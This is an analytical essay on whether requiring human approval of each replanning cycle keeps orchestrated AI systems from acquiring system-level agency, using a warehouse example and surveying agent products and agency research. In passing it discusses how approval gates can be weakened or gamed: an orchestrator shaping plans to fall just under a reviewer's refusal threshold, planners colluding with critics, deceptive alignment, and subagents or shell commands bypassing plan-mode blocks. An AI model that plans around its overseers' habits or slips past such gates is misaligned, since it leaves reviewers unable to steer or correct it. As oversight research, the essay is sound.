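# Whether Human Review Between Replanning Cycles Prevents System-Level Agency in AI Compositions

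## What does a replanning loop with human approval look like?

Many AI products now consist of several AI systems working on one job under a coordinating program. The program breaks the job into steps, assigns each step to a suitable system, checks the results, and changes the plan when they fall short. This loop may repeat a few times in an hour, or every day for years. The longer it runs, the more reasonable it is to ask whether the whole system is pursuing a goal, roughly as a company does, even though each part only does a small job. One proposed safeguard is to require a person to approve each new plan before it takes effect.

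An AI service is an AI system that delivers a bounded result for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) bases its account of advanced AI on such services and gives the example of machine translation, where the job ends once the system returns the translated text. Some services coordinate others. The orchestrator makes plans, assigns steps to AI services and monitors results. A replanning cycle is one round of planning, acting, measuring the result and revising the plan. At an approval gate, the system must stop until a person, the reviewer, accepts, changes or rejects what it proposes. The composite is the orchestrator, AI services and reviewer together.

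A composition has system-level agency if it pursues a goal as a whole, persisting across cycles and adapting to obstacles, whether or not any component pursues that goal. The idea that a group can have goals or abilities its members lack is common in the literature on multi-agent AI. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates the emergence of dangerous capabilities from the emergence of dangerous goals, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has a heading for "emergent collective agency" in populations of agents that meet in open environments. Orchestrated systems are more orderly than open populations, and *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) fits them better because it ties agency to whether a system takes goal-directed actions, models their outcomes, and adapts when the link between action and outcome changes. On that view, a system can have a high degree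 of agency through the interactions of its parts, even when the parts are much simpler. Drexler, who favours services, also warned that coupled services might become agent-like. A system is instead tool-like if its user's decisions set its direction and it stops when the user stops.

### One day in a spare-parts warehouse

Suppose a manufacturer of industrial pumps keeps spare parts in stock. Its orchestrator works with three AI services. A forecasting service predicts demand for each part, a purchasing service places orders with suppliers, and a shipping service moves parts between depots and to customers. The orchestrator's one standing goal is to keep stock-outs (customer orders the warehouse cannot fill from the shelf) under 2% of all orders. It replans every morning, and a manager must approve each plan before it takes effect.

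On a Tuesday, the orchestrator starts the cycle with the 2% target, the purchasing budget, current stock, pending deliveries, the results of Monday's plan, and a record of what the manager has accepted and rejected. Stock-outs are at 2.4%. The forecasting service predicts a rise in demand for a shaft seal, and delivery records show that the usual supplier has been late twice this month. The orchestrator drafts a plan to buy 300 seals from a second supplier at a higher price, move 80 seals from the northern depot to the southern one, and pay for both by letting stocks of a slow-selling gasket run down.

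In *Kaer* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems that replan under security policies, the plan is an ordered sequence of subtasks, each assigned to exactly one agent. The orchestrator gives each subtask the saved outputs it needs from earlier steps. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (Kim and Hruschka, 2026) instead draws the plan as a graph, with subtasks as nodes and lines showing which subtasks depend on data from others. With a graph, the manager could quickly see that the seal purchase depends on the forecast, and that a doubtful forecast casts doubt on every step that relies on it.

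The plan then goes to the gate, where the system's design determines what the manager sees. According to Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback*, its coding agent Jules shows the user a plain-language description of what it will do, steps that can be expanded, and any assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends showing the action, the reason for it, what will change and how to undo it. For the manager, that would mean the seals, the late supplier, the extra cost and the cancellation terms. Neither list includes the plans that the orchestrator considered and dropped. So the manager judges one proposal based on the orchestrator's own case for it, and would have to ask to learn that a much cheaper plan would have left stock-outs at 2.1%.

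If the manager accepts, the services carry out their steps, the orchestrator records what happened, and on Wednesday morning it measures stock-outs again and drafts the next plan.

Microsoft's Agent Framework, a toolkit for building multi-agent systems, already includes a loop of this kind, called Magentic. The orchestrator, a program Microsoft calls the "manager", writes an initial plan, which a person may review. It then assigns each subtask to an agent, assesses progress, and updates the plan. If progress stalls, it replans automatically, again with optional human review. The loop continues until the task is complete or the system reaches a limit, which the sample code sets at ten rounds. The Python version has left preview with a 1.0 release, according to *Microsoft's Agent Framework Reaches 1.0 on Orchestration, Betting on Manager-Led Coordination*.

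Plan review in this framework is off unless a developer turns it on. Microsoft describes human review after the first plan and after a stall, but mentions none when the orchestrator routinely updates the plan. By that description, a revision can take effect without human approval, which the safeguard is supposed to prevent.

### Edits, refusals and silence

The manager can also edit the plan or ask for a new one. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, can open the proposed plan in a text editor and change it before work begins. Kim and Hruschka's prototype lets the user rearrange the graph of subtasks by hand. In both cases, the plan that takes effect includes the reviewer's own edits. With Microsoft's "revise" option, the reviewer writes a comment and the orchestrator drafts the plan again. Commenting takes less effort than editing,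 but it leaves the drafting to the orchestrator. If the manager writes "too expensive", the orchestrator chooses which cost to cut, and the manager has to read the new plan to find out which one it chose.

Rejecting a plan stops that plan but doesn't change the goal. If the order for 300 seals is rejected, stock-outs remain at 2.4% or worse, and on Wednesday the orchestrator proposes something else. The spare-parts manager could refuse the second supplier every day for a month without changing the 2% target that keeps producing the proposal. Microsoft's framework offers only approval and revision, with no plain refusal, and the negative answer in Claude Code is to keep planning. xAI's *Plan Mode*, the manual page for a similar coding agent, lists a separate command that quits the plan and turns planning off. A refusal also doesn't undo finished work. Under *Kaer*'s rules, replanning keeps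 finished subtasks and replaces only the pending ones, so every later plan has to account for the seals that arrived last week.

Designs differ most in what happens when the user doesn't respond. In xAI's agent, the plan waits until the user approves it or quits. Jules runs a timer and eventually goes ahead with the plan if the user is away, which Google presents as a convenience because people don't have to watch the agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests repeating the notification, falling back on a safe default, or aborting. Microsoft's sample code treats pressing Enter without typing anything as approval. A gate with a timer is not an approval gate in the strict sense, because the system can proceed without an answer. It gives the user a chance to object, which is a weaker safeguard. In the spare-parts warehouse, a new plan does not take effect if the manager doesn't respond, and the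 services continue only with what the manager approved earlier.

### Approving a plan and approving an action

Approving Tuesday's plan means accepting which shortage to tackle, which supplier to use, and which other part gets lower priority. The plan leaves details open, so if the second supplier has only 200 seals, some component has to decide whether 200 is enough. Approving an action means accepting one purchase order for 300 seals at a stated price, which leaves almost nothing open but shows very little of the system's overall direction. A manager who approves thirty sensible orders in a week may never notice that together they have moved most of the company's business to one supplier. Because system-level agency concerns direction across cycles, reviewing plans bears on it more directly than reviewing individual actions, which is better for catching a wrong quantity or an unwanted deletion.

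Current products contain both kinds of approval gate. In Manual mode, Claude Code stops before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In plan mode, it normally cannot edit the user's source code until the user approves a plan. The user can then approve the plan and review each edit, or use a single keystroke to approve it and switch to "auto mode", in which a second AI model, a classifier, checks later actions in the user's place. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most subscribers in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives as one reason that people approve single requests far more readily than plans.

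Besides plan review, Microsoft's framework likewise has tools that pause the workflow until a person approves their use. xAI still requires plan approval when users have switched off action approvals, but it acknowledges two gaps. Although plan mode blocks the editing tools, a shell command can still write to a file, and subagents (helpers to which the main agent delegates) do not inherit the block. Google's *Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (2026), by contrast, announced a second AI agent that criticises and refines plans no person will review, and reported a 9.5% reduction in task failure rates. That result is a good reason to use a critic, but a critic does not put a person's decision into the loop.

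Delegation creates a further gap between the two kinds of approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* points out that a subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message, so every task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when a task is handed over, while the system can still distinguish an agent's choice from a user's request. The warehouse has the same problem. When the purchasing service receives an order for seals, it cannot determine whether the manager approved it on Tuesday or the orchestrator added it that afternoon. A check outside the service has to compare the order with the plan.

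People who write about oversight distinguish three positions. A person in the loop must approve before the system acts, a person on the loop watches and can intervene, and a person out of the loop does neither. The position depends on the kind of decision, so one manager can be in the loop for the daily plan, on the loop for shipments that appear on a screen with a cancel button, and out of the loop for the choice of packaging. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* uses three similar tiers. Payments and deletions wait for approval, emails and file changes go ahead with a notice and a way to undo them, and searches simply run.

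Whoever configures the system decides which steps need human approval. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of agent design, treats autonomy as a setting of the software around the model that can be adjusted for each task and tool. It describes agents that run alone until a risk signal, such as an irreversible operation or low confidence, sends the decision to a person. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) places the user as approver one level below the user as observer. An observer can read the activity logs and press an emergency off switch but has no other role. The paper lists preventing disengagement and "meaningless approvals" as an open problem for the approver level.

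### The claim

The claim behind the safeguard is that a composite stays tool-like and has no system-level agency if a person must approve every new plan before it takes effect, no matter how capable the composite's services are or how many cycles it runs.

"Any new plan" includes revisions made halfway through a cycle, and "approved" requires an answer from the reviewer. A system that updates its plan between reviews or treats silence as consent therefore fails the condition and cannot count as evidence for or against the claim. The condition does not specify how the reviewer reaches an answer, and much of the dispute is about whether a bare yes is enough. The reviewer is also an agent, so the composite always contains at least one, but the claim is about whose decisions set the direction of the composite as a whole.

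Suppose the manager approves 250 plans in a year, and stock-outs stay under 2% despite a supplier's strike and a fire in the southern depot. If the manager's choices shaped which suppliers the company came to depend on and how much it paid for reliability, the composite worked as a very good tool. But if anyone in that job would have approved the same plans, the composite pursued its target around each obstacle without the manager's judgement steering it, despite the daily approvals. That would be a counterexample to the claim that human review between replanning cycles prevents system-level agency.

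People also defend human review as a way to prevent accidents, which is a different claim from saying that it prevents system-level agency. A tool can cause an accident. If the manager misses a slip and approves 3,000 seals instead of 300, the company wastes money, but the mistake doesn't make the system an agent. Conversely, a composite with a firm direction of its own might run for years without a costly mistake. Evidence that reviewers overlook errors therefore counts directly against review as accident prevention, but it counts against the claim about agency only to the extent that it shows the reviewers' answers no longer shape what the system does next.

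Review can also assign responsibility. When the manager signs plan 212, the company can hold the manager accountable for it, even if the manager barely read it. This may be useful, and it may even make people read more carefully. But the manager would be just as accountable in a year when their decisions changed nothing.

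## Why might approval at each cycle keep AI services tool-like?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, makes the fullest case for the claim. When his report on AI services came out in 2019, many people in AI safety expected very capable AI to arrive as a single agent that plans and acts to achieve its own goals. Drexler argued that people could get the same capabilities from many services with limited jobs, and keep the important choices for themselves. He never explicitly states the claim about replanning cycles, but his texts contain nearly all the parts of an argument for it.

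### Speed and the value of being asked

An approval gate takes time, and a competitor without one may move faster. Drexler answers part of this worry by separating participation, guidance and monitoring. A person who participates acts inside the process and may delay it. Guidance means setting objectives and assessing results. Monitoring means watching things such as information flows and resource use, so that someone can step in. Both can happen outside the process, so neither has to slow it down.

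This gives only limited support to approval gates. The warehouse manager who must accept Tuesday's plan before it takes effect is participating, and Drexler is willing to give up participation for speed. He is also discussing only basic AI research, such as work on algorithms and training methods, which need not affect the outside world directly. A system that buys and ships pump seals is an application, and he leaves applications out of this part of the argument, except to say that developing many of them will take "extensive human involvement".

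Drexler's account of planning services is more useful here. His example is engineering design with limited materials, time and money. A conversational interface turns a client's request into a rough concept, a second layer turns the concept into technical specifications, and the core of the system generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. No component has the task of improving itself or steering the world as a whole towards a preferred state, although Drexler admits that the system looks like the kind of AI people fear, since it models the world, makes plans and talks to humans. He adds that work outside the assigned task wastes resources, so developers who select for efficiency will tend to select against it.

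In this setting, Drexler calls human oversight "a source of value". The purpose of a design is to give people what they want, so finding out what they want is part of the job. The warehouse orchestrator likewise cannot infer from a demand forecast whether the company would rather pay more for seals or risk running out of gaskets. Asking the manager makes the plan better, which gives the company a commercial reason to keep the approval gate. That reason would weaken if the orchestrator learned to predict the manager's answers, and Drexler recommends supplementing oversight with models of human approval. He also warns that oversight is not enough to avoid "enormous problems", because a system can give people what they think they want and still harm them.

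Drexler answers the concern about speed mainly by distinguishing tactical from strategic decisions. In missile defence or high-frequency trading, a human decision would come too late, so he expects competition to favour machine control. Strategic decisions have higher stakes, less urgency and less obvious criteria. For these, an AI system that could make an excellent decision could instead suggest several excellent options and let a person choose. A strategy chosen slowly can still allow a fast response. His example is US nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades and which provides for immediate counterstrikes. The manager could likewise approve a plan on Tuesday that includes what to do if a supplier fails on Wednesday.

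Drexler concludes that senior decision-makers will probably keep their authority, because the risks would grow and the benefits shrink as they delegated higher-level decisions. This forecast about incentives needs checking against what organisations have done when automation became fast and reliable.

### The open agency

In 2023 Drexler adapted the idea to language models as the open agency model. "Agency" here means something like an organisation, not system-level agency. The model starts from the fact that a language model can produce many different answers to one prompt, most of which people throw away. An open agency runs a replanning cycle with separate roles. People supply the goal as a prompt, several models draft competing plans, and independent critics help compare them. Specialised agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules, while separate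 monitors report results that guide the next revision.

Separating planning from acting on the plan is supposed to make the system easier to correct and understand. A single agent might defend its goal against change, whereas a planning model simply receives a new prompt. A single agent might also keep its plan hidden. In an open agency, other components have to interpret the plan to act on it, so a person may be able to read it too. Drexler suggests rejecting plans that come with poor explanations. He also says that the division is between roles, and that one very capable model could fill any or all of them. In that case, the limits on each service come from how people assign and check its work, since the model itself could do much more.

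Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) specifies that a person picks the plan, while the 2023 text mentions human guidance without specifying this. AI systems compete to propose plans, humans choose among them with advice from other AI systems that compete to find problems, specialised agents do the work, and monitoring systems report to humans. Of all his descriptions, this comes closest to an approval gate, but it requires considerably more than the warehouse has. The warehouse manager sees one plan and the orchestrator's own case for it, whereas a manager using Drexler's approach would see several plans and would probably have found the much cheaper one that left stock-outs at 2.1%.

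Critics' advice is of little use if they collude with the planners. According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, collusion is easier among a few similar systems that communicate freely and meet repeatedly in decisions they can observe, and harder when a single defector can spoil the scheme. A designer can control most of these conditions, but making each decision stand alone is difficult in a replanning loop, because the loop is meant to learn from the previous round. The warehouse orchestrator, for example, starts each morning with a record of what the manager has accepted and rejected. A designer could withhold that record from the critics, but the planner needs at least some of it.

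*Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's summary of two years of essays, repeats the division of roles and makes a stronger claim about correction. He argues that if every plan includes arrangements for revising it, the problem of a system that resists correction does not arise. In his framework, assessment also informs the revision of "both means and ends". The manager's gate covers only the means, so by Drexler's standard someone should also review, perhaps every quarter, whether 2% is still the right target.

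He supports this by comparing AI services with human institutions. Spacecraft reach the Moon although no single person understands the whole project and no unified agent controls it. The comparison is good evidence that people can divide very difficult work into supervised tasks, but weaker evidence that the result has no direction of its own. A space programme can pursue one goal for years, through accidents and changes of staff, even when officials approve every stage.

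### The argument in steps

A version of the argument that fits the replanning loop would run as follows.

1. Every AI service, including the one that drafts plans, works on a bounded task and pursues nothing beyond it. (Empirical)
2. The standing goal is an input that people can change or withdraw at any cycle, and the system does not resist the change. (Empirical)
3. No new plan takes effect until a person accepts it, and the services do only what the accepted plan allows. (A design requirement, though whether a given system meets it is empirical)
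4. The reviewer understands the plan, has real alternatives to it, and decides by their own judgement. (Empirical)
5. If all of this holds, any direction that persists from one cycle to the next comes from people's decisions. (Conceptual)
6. Review costs so little compared with its benefits that organisations will keep doing it. (Empirical)

The first five steps lead to the conclusion that the composite is tool-like, and the sixth is that it will stay that way. Drexler defends the empirical steps mainly with engineering practice, the structure of tasks and the example of organisations. This makes it plausible that a careful designer could satisfy those steps, but it doesn't establish how often real systems and reviewers do.

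The argument also requires the services to be bounded, because approval alone would not remove an agent's long-term goal. A company could require the same approval from a single agent with such a goal, and the agent would keep proposing plans that served it, adapting them to whatever the reviewer had refused. One critic of the open agency model made a similar point, that people could add human gatekeeping to a unified agent as well. Drexler's case therefore supports a narrower claim, that approval keeps bounded services from combining into a system with its own goals. The claim about replanning cycles is supposed to hold no matter how capable the services are.

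It isn't obvious what "bounded" should mean for an orchestrator. In 2019, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo asked whether a service with a bounded objective would seize extra resources if they helped it meet that objective. Rohin Shah, another researcher, answered that it would, and said the hope was that a time limit would leave the service no way to gather and use many resources within the task. That is a reasonable hope for a translation that takes two seconds. The warehouse orchestrator also plans for only one day, but the next morning it gets the same target again, along with the results of everything it did before. Each plan might therefore be bounded even if the sequence of plans is not. *Role Architectures*, another of Drexler's articles, recommends episodic tasks to keep language models focused and predictable, but a system that needs to remember last week's late deliveries cannot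 start completely fresh.

In the fourth step, a person who picks one plan out of four supplies only two bits of information, since two yes-or-no answers are enough to identify the choice. A reader of the 2023 proposal pointed out that picking one out of four billion would still supply only about 32 bits, while a plan for an advanced task contains at least kilobytes. The reader therefore thought repeated feedback would use people's time better than choosing from a long list.

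For a bare yes or no, the most a reviewer can supply is one bit per plan, and only if both answers are equally likely. With 250 plans a year, that comes to 250 bits. If the manager approves 98% of them, the average falls to about 0.14 bits, or 35 bits for the whole year:

$$-0.98\log_2 0.98 - 0.02\log_2 0.02 \approx 0.14$$

These figures measure how much the manager's answers add, and they show that almost all the content of the plans comes from the orchestrator unless the manager also edits, comments or sets conditions. They don't measure how much the answers matter, and a single refusal could, for example, keep a factory open.

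### What Drexler concedes

Drexler leaves the conceptual step most open. He writes that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents", and calls for two kinds of research into how coupled services might come to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. One is on how to design stable, reliable and transparent systems, and the other is on agents, to learn what a system with emergent agent-like behaviour would look like. Neither would be necessary if bounded parts and human approval were already known to be enough to prevent such behaviour.

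In 2025 Drexler applied a similar caution to orchestrators. *Orchestrating Intelligence* describes humans "conducting while AI systems perform", but it also notes that a model specialised in orchestration could direct enormous AI resources with minimal capabilities of its own, and that new combinations of safe components can bring new risks. He still considers this arrangement easier to manage than a single large model, because designers can restrict what the orchestrator knows and watch how it coordinates the others. That may well be right, but it also means that safety-testing each warehouse service on its own would leave out the orchestrator, the component that matters most.

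In his defence of speed, Drexler also concedes that people who are short of time could pick from the AI's menu by a "quick, gut choice", since everything on it should be very good. If every option is excellent, this is a sensible way to avoid delay and may be adequate for preventing accidents. But it is a poor way to set direction, because whoever wrote the menu has already decided what the person can choose, and the person has no time to ask what is missing. An adviser built to have its suggestions accepted, a danger Drexler discusses separately, could exploit this.

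Drexler also says that an approved strategy could allow for "great flexibility under extraordinary circumstances". This makes fast responses possible, but the more flexibility a strategy allows, the more decisions move from the reviewer to the system. In the extreme case, the manager could approve a plan to "keep stock-outs under 2% by whatever purchases are necessary". Every purchase would then fall under an approved plan, but the manager would have decided almost none of them. Drexler expects that sudden, large and unforeseen changes of strategy will rarely be needed, so he presumably has much narrower permissions in mind. Still, requiring approval does not by itself determine how specific a plan must be.

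*Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists several remaining risks, including reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended job) and deceptive alignment (behaving well in training while holding other aims). Drexler regards these as engineering and governance problems, and denies that high capability makes them inevitable. Deceptive alignment is the more serious of the two for the argument about replanning, because a planner with hidden aims would not be a bounded service, and its plans could look ordinary to human reviewers.

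### A finger over the stop button

Richard Ngo replied to the report in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), which he based partly on conversations with Drexler. He expected companies to remove people from the loop for efficiency. If a chief executive cannot improve on the strategy that one AI system recommends, or on the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive. The separate systems would then merge into one that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an unlimited goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats.

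Ngo also doubted that the service that combined the others could stay bounded. It would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long training episodes, to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build it out of bounded services too, in which case they disagreed about whether such a design could compete with a more unified one.

In the discussion of efficiency that followed, Shah agreed that people would leave the loop for tactical decisions that need a quick response, as in war or surgery. For strategic decisions, Shah weakly expected people to stay in the loop until AI had helped to achieve things like curing cancer and ending global poverty, because people are risk-averse. Shah compared this to following nearly every instruction from Google Maps but checking that the route doesn't lead onto a closed road. Shah thought the human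 check need not slow things down much, which would limit the advantage of companies run entirely by AI. The AI adviser would do most of the thinking, and the person would only check that the result made sense, perhaps with help from other AI services.

Ngo replied that being in the loop in this sense was irrelevant, because the AI would be "doing its own thing" while the person merely stood ready to stop it. He compared the AI to today's chief executives and people to today's boards of directors.

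Shah was no longer sure which claim they were disputing, but replied that people have significant control over chief executives, at least compared with the control they imagine having over a superintelligent agent with a long-term goal. Ngo thought chief executives were perhaps the most single-minded human optimisers. He argued that they have a clear measure of success and a very wide range of possible actions, and that advising one is nearly as hard as doing the job, because almost all the work is thinking. If an AI did the job well, it would be hard to tell whether it cared about moral limits or was only observing them for now. Shah accepted that an AI chief executive would be risky, but thought it would be very different from a system that literally maximises a long-term goal. They agreed that much depends on whether large, open-ended tasks can be broken into bounded ones.

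Shah is right about speed only if a competitor would save little time by skipping the check. That doesn't follow from the AI doing most of the thinking. If the orchestrator drafts a plan in ten minutes and the manager takes thirty to read it, review takes up three-quarters of the planning time. If a better model cuts the drafting to one minute, that share rises to about 97%. The company would hardly notice the delay if it made one plan a day, but the manager could not keep up with a plan every fifteen minutes. Shah's position is therefore strongest when something other than the AI, such as delivery times or annual budgets, limits how often decisions are made.

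The reviewer must also be able to recognise the problem, and growing dependence on one supplier is harder to recognise than a closed road. The map example also looks safer than the warehouse because the driver chose the destination. Someone who follows every turn to their mother's house is still using the app as a tool, mostly because they chose where to go, while their checks along the way catch errors. If the same is true of the warehouse, the person who set the 2% target may do more to keep the system tool-like than the manager who approves the daily plans.

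Ngo's comparison between approval and a stop button holds only if the reviewer approves plans almost regardless of what they contain. Otherwise, the two have opposite defaults. If the manager resigns and nobody takes over, an orchestrator that needs approval can start nothing new, whereas a system with only a stop button carries on. Requiring approval therefore makes the system stop when its user stops, even if that user was careless, but it cannot ensure that a careless user's decisions set the direction. Ngo's comparison also assumes that the AI has a "thing" of its own to do, which means that some part of the composite, or the loop as a whole, must have a goal beyond the current plan. If Drexler is right that orchestration can itself be divided into bounded services, the parts give no reason to expect such a goal, and Ngo's argument would depend on the loop as a whole having one.

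The comparison with boards supports Shah's argument about safety more than his argument about agency. A board that can dismiss the chief executive has real control, and most people would much rather have that arrangement than an AI that nobody can dismiss. But an executive may choose a company's markets, products and acquisitions for ten years while the board approves every major decision and never seriously considers another course. Although the board could have stopped the executive at any time, the executive would still have mostly set the company's direction.

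## If a human must approve every plan, where is the agency?

Unlike a company whose chief executive steers it past the board, the warehouse has no obvious agent. Someone at the company chose the 2% target, the orchestrator drafts plans to meet it, and the manager approves each one, so the goal behind a year of purchases might belong to the manager, the orchestrator, or the composite. Philosophers and computer scientists have developed several tests of agency that apply here. The results depend on where the tester draws the boundary of the system and on how the manager uses the power to refuse.

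*Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees: representing the world, having goals, estimating the value of possible actions, choosing among them, planning, learning from results, and autonomy, which is the ability to do the other six without outside control. Chai and Railton count AI systems as agents even though people still supply most of their goals, as when a passenger tells a driverless car where to go. On their account, typing "2%" into the orchestrator doesn't make it a tool. The approval gate doesn't either, since it mainly reduces autonomy. The orchestrator still represents stock, compares plans and learns from Monday's results when a person has to approve each plan.

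### Predicting the warehouse

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has beliefs and goals if treating it as if it had them reliably predicts what it does, even if nobody has first found the goal inside it. Suppose a fire closes the southern depot. Someone who knows only the 2% target and the stock records might predict that the next plans will send seals straight from the northern depot and pay for faster delivery. If such predictions stay accurate through the fire, a strike and a change of manager, the target explains the composite's behaviour better than anything about the people in it, and by Dennett's standard the composite has the goal. If the predictions keep failing until the predictor learns that the manager distrusts new suppliers, some of the direction comes from the manager.

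The change of manager is the most informative of these events because fires and strikes show only whether the composite adapts. Replacing the manager changes the reviewer, so it shows whether the way the composite adapts depends on who is reviewing.

Prediction alone is a loose standard, though. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can describe any system with outputs as pursuing something. They could say that even a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20° has the goal of setting it to 20°. Dennett would answer that the description has to be useful, and a goal that only restates the behaviour doesn't help predict anything new. The warehouse has a related problem. Stock-outs might stay below 2% because customers ordered little that year, and the record would look much as if the system had pursued that target skilfully.

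### Changing what actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) tries to distinguish by experiment between systems that pursue an outcome and systems that produce it by luck. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm would change its price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

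In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares, and there is a 90% chance that some cheese is in the square to the right. The experimenter lowers that chance to 10% and lets the mouse learn of the change over repeated trials. If the mouse starts going left, it was going right because of the cheese. As a check, the experimenter can also cut the link between the mouse's moves and all their consequences. Changing where the cheese is should then make no difference to what the mouse does.

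Whether something is an agent already depends on what we count as part of the system. A thermostat won't adapt if someone rewires the heater to cool the room, so it fails the test on its own. But a designer who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process pass together. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning, in which an AI system learns from rewards. They conclude that the training process is an agent, but that the system generally isn't one once it has stopped learning.

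A replanning loop restores some of that adaptation. Suppose southern customers begin to accept next-day delivery from the north, so that moving seals between depots no longer prevents stock-outs. A forecasting service that runs once and finishes can't respond to this, but the orchestrator measures results every morning and would probably stop paying for the transfers within a week or two. The loop can therefore pass a test that its services, taken one run at a time, would fail. This is a problem for the argument that a system built from bounded services stays a tool.

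Parts can also have different objectives from the whole. In an actor-critic learning system, the critic estimates the reward for each possible action and the actor picks the action with the highest estimate. The critic's objective is accuracy and the actor's is to follow the critic, so neither has reward as its objective. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when they model the parts separately, but one agent with an incentive to influence the reward when they model them as a unit. They consider both descriptions accurate. A forecasting service built to be accurate and a purchasing service built to follow its forecasts could likewise combine into an agent with an objective that neither service has.

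Nobody supervises the actor and the critic, but in another of the paper's examples, a human can override the AI's decisions before they take effect. The method still classifies the AI as an agent. It also finds that how the AI chooses depends on how the human overrides it, because ignoring the overrides would usually lead to worse results by the AI's own measure. The spare-parts gate works similarly. If the records show that the manager refuses any plan costing more than $20,000, a capable orchestrator will draft plans that cost $19,500.

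This is a worked model, not an observation of a deployed system, and it assumes that the AI has a goal, so it can't show that the warehouse orchestrator has one. But it shows that an agent remains an agent when a person can overrule each of its decisions, and that the agent then plans around the person's habits as it would any other fact.

We can run the same experiment on the manager by telling them that every approved order now commits the company to that supplier for five years. A manager who decides for their own reasons will start refusing some orders, while one who approves everything or tosses a coin will carry on as before. Like the rock in the pipe, those last two don't respond to consequences within this loop, although they are agents in the rest of their lives. Kenton and colleagues remark that people may be almost perfectly agentic in some contexts and "manipulable like tools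 in others".

If a human and a robot share one objective, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this result incorrect, trace it to a broken assumption, and hope to fix it. The result therefore doesn't show that a manager and an orchestrator who both pursue the 2% target form one agent.

The other weakness is that if the model leaves out a real decision, the method mislabels whatever that decision directly affects as a decision. An auditor who left out the orchestrator's drafting would label the approved plan a decision, and could easily credit it to the person who signed. A company's approval log makes this mistake more likely because it lists signatures but omits the plans that the orchestrator dropped.

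### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, object that the causal test gives only a yes or a no, and that drawing the same causal model in a different way can reverse the answer. They return to Dennett's idea and turn it into a number. A system is directed at a goal to the extent that the goal helps predict its choices:

$$\mathrm{MEG}_{U}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'\in\Pi_U}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

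Here $U$ is the goal, $\pi$ is the system's actual way of choosing, $D$ is a decision, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available for it, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options. $\Pi_U$ is a set of imaginary decision-makers covering every possible level of success at $U$, each behaving as randomly as its level allows. MEG (maximum entropy goal-directedness) measures how much better the most predictive of these decision-makers predicts the system's real choices than a random guess does.

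MacDermott and colleagues also use a mouse as an example, and theirs can see where the cheese is. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing between left and right. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores zero, as does any system that cannot affect the goal in question.

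In the warehouse example, suppose the orchestrator proposes a plan every morning that would reduce stock-outs, and the composite either adopts it or keeps the old plan. Half of the proposals would also deepen the company's dependence on one supplier. The formula gives these daily scores for the composite under three managers. The composite achieves the goal in the right-hand column when it adopts a plan that doesn't deepen dependence or rejects one that does.

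| What the manager does | Goal: reduce stock-outs | Goal: reduce stock-outs unless this deepens dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Approves every plan | 0.69 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Refuses plans that deepen dependence | 0 | 0.69 |

If a manager approves every plan, the composite pursues the orchestrator's target exactly as it would without a manager. A manager who decides by coin toss and one who decides for a reason may both approve half the plans. They can't be told apart by approval rates alone, although only the one who decides for a reason gives the composite any direction.

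The composite in the bottom row is as goal-directed as the one in the top row. A thoughtful manager changes which goal the whole system pursues by adding something that the orchestrator's target leaves out. If system-level agency meant only goal-directedness, good review would not prevent it, and a carpenter with a hammer would have it too. It is more useful to ask where the composite's goal comes from.

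Scores for a real warehouse would be harder to interpret. MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a small simulated world where a system has to reach a goal while avoiding a cliff. A system that always chose the best route scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square, but only 16.8 when it was three squares long, because more routes then did well and success was weaker evidence of pursuit. (With four squares the score rose slightly, to 18.9.) If almost any sensible plan keeps a warehouse's stock-outs under 2%, meeting that target is weak evidence of what the composite is directed at. Meeting it in a year with a strike and a fire would be stronger evidence.

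The score also depends heavily on which variables the tester includes. A manager who approves everything is perfectly predictable given the goal "approve everything", so scoring people or AI systems against their own outputs isn't very informative. And if nobody measures dependence on one supplier, the composite can be strongly directed towards that dependence and still get a low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat the score as the evidence that a set of variables provides, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't establish a lack of goal-directedness. They also recommend including the instruction itself among the variables when a system takes its goal as an input. For the orchestrator, this means changing 2% to 4% and checking whether its plans change to match. If they do, it is following the company's instruction, but if it keeps buying for 2%, the company no longer controls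 the target.

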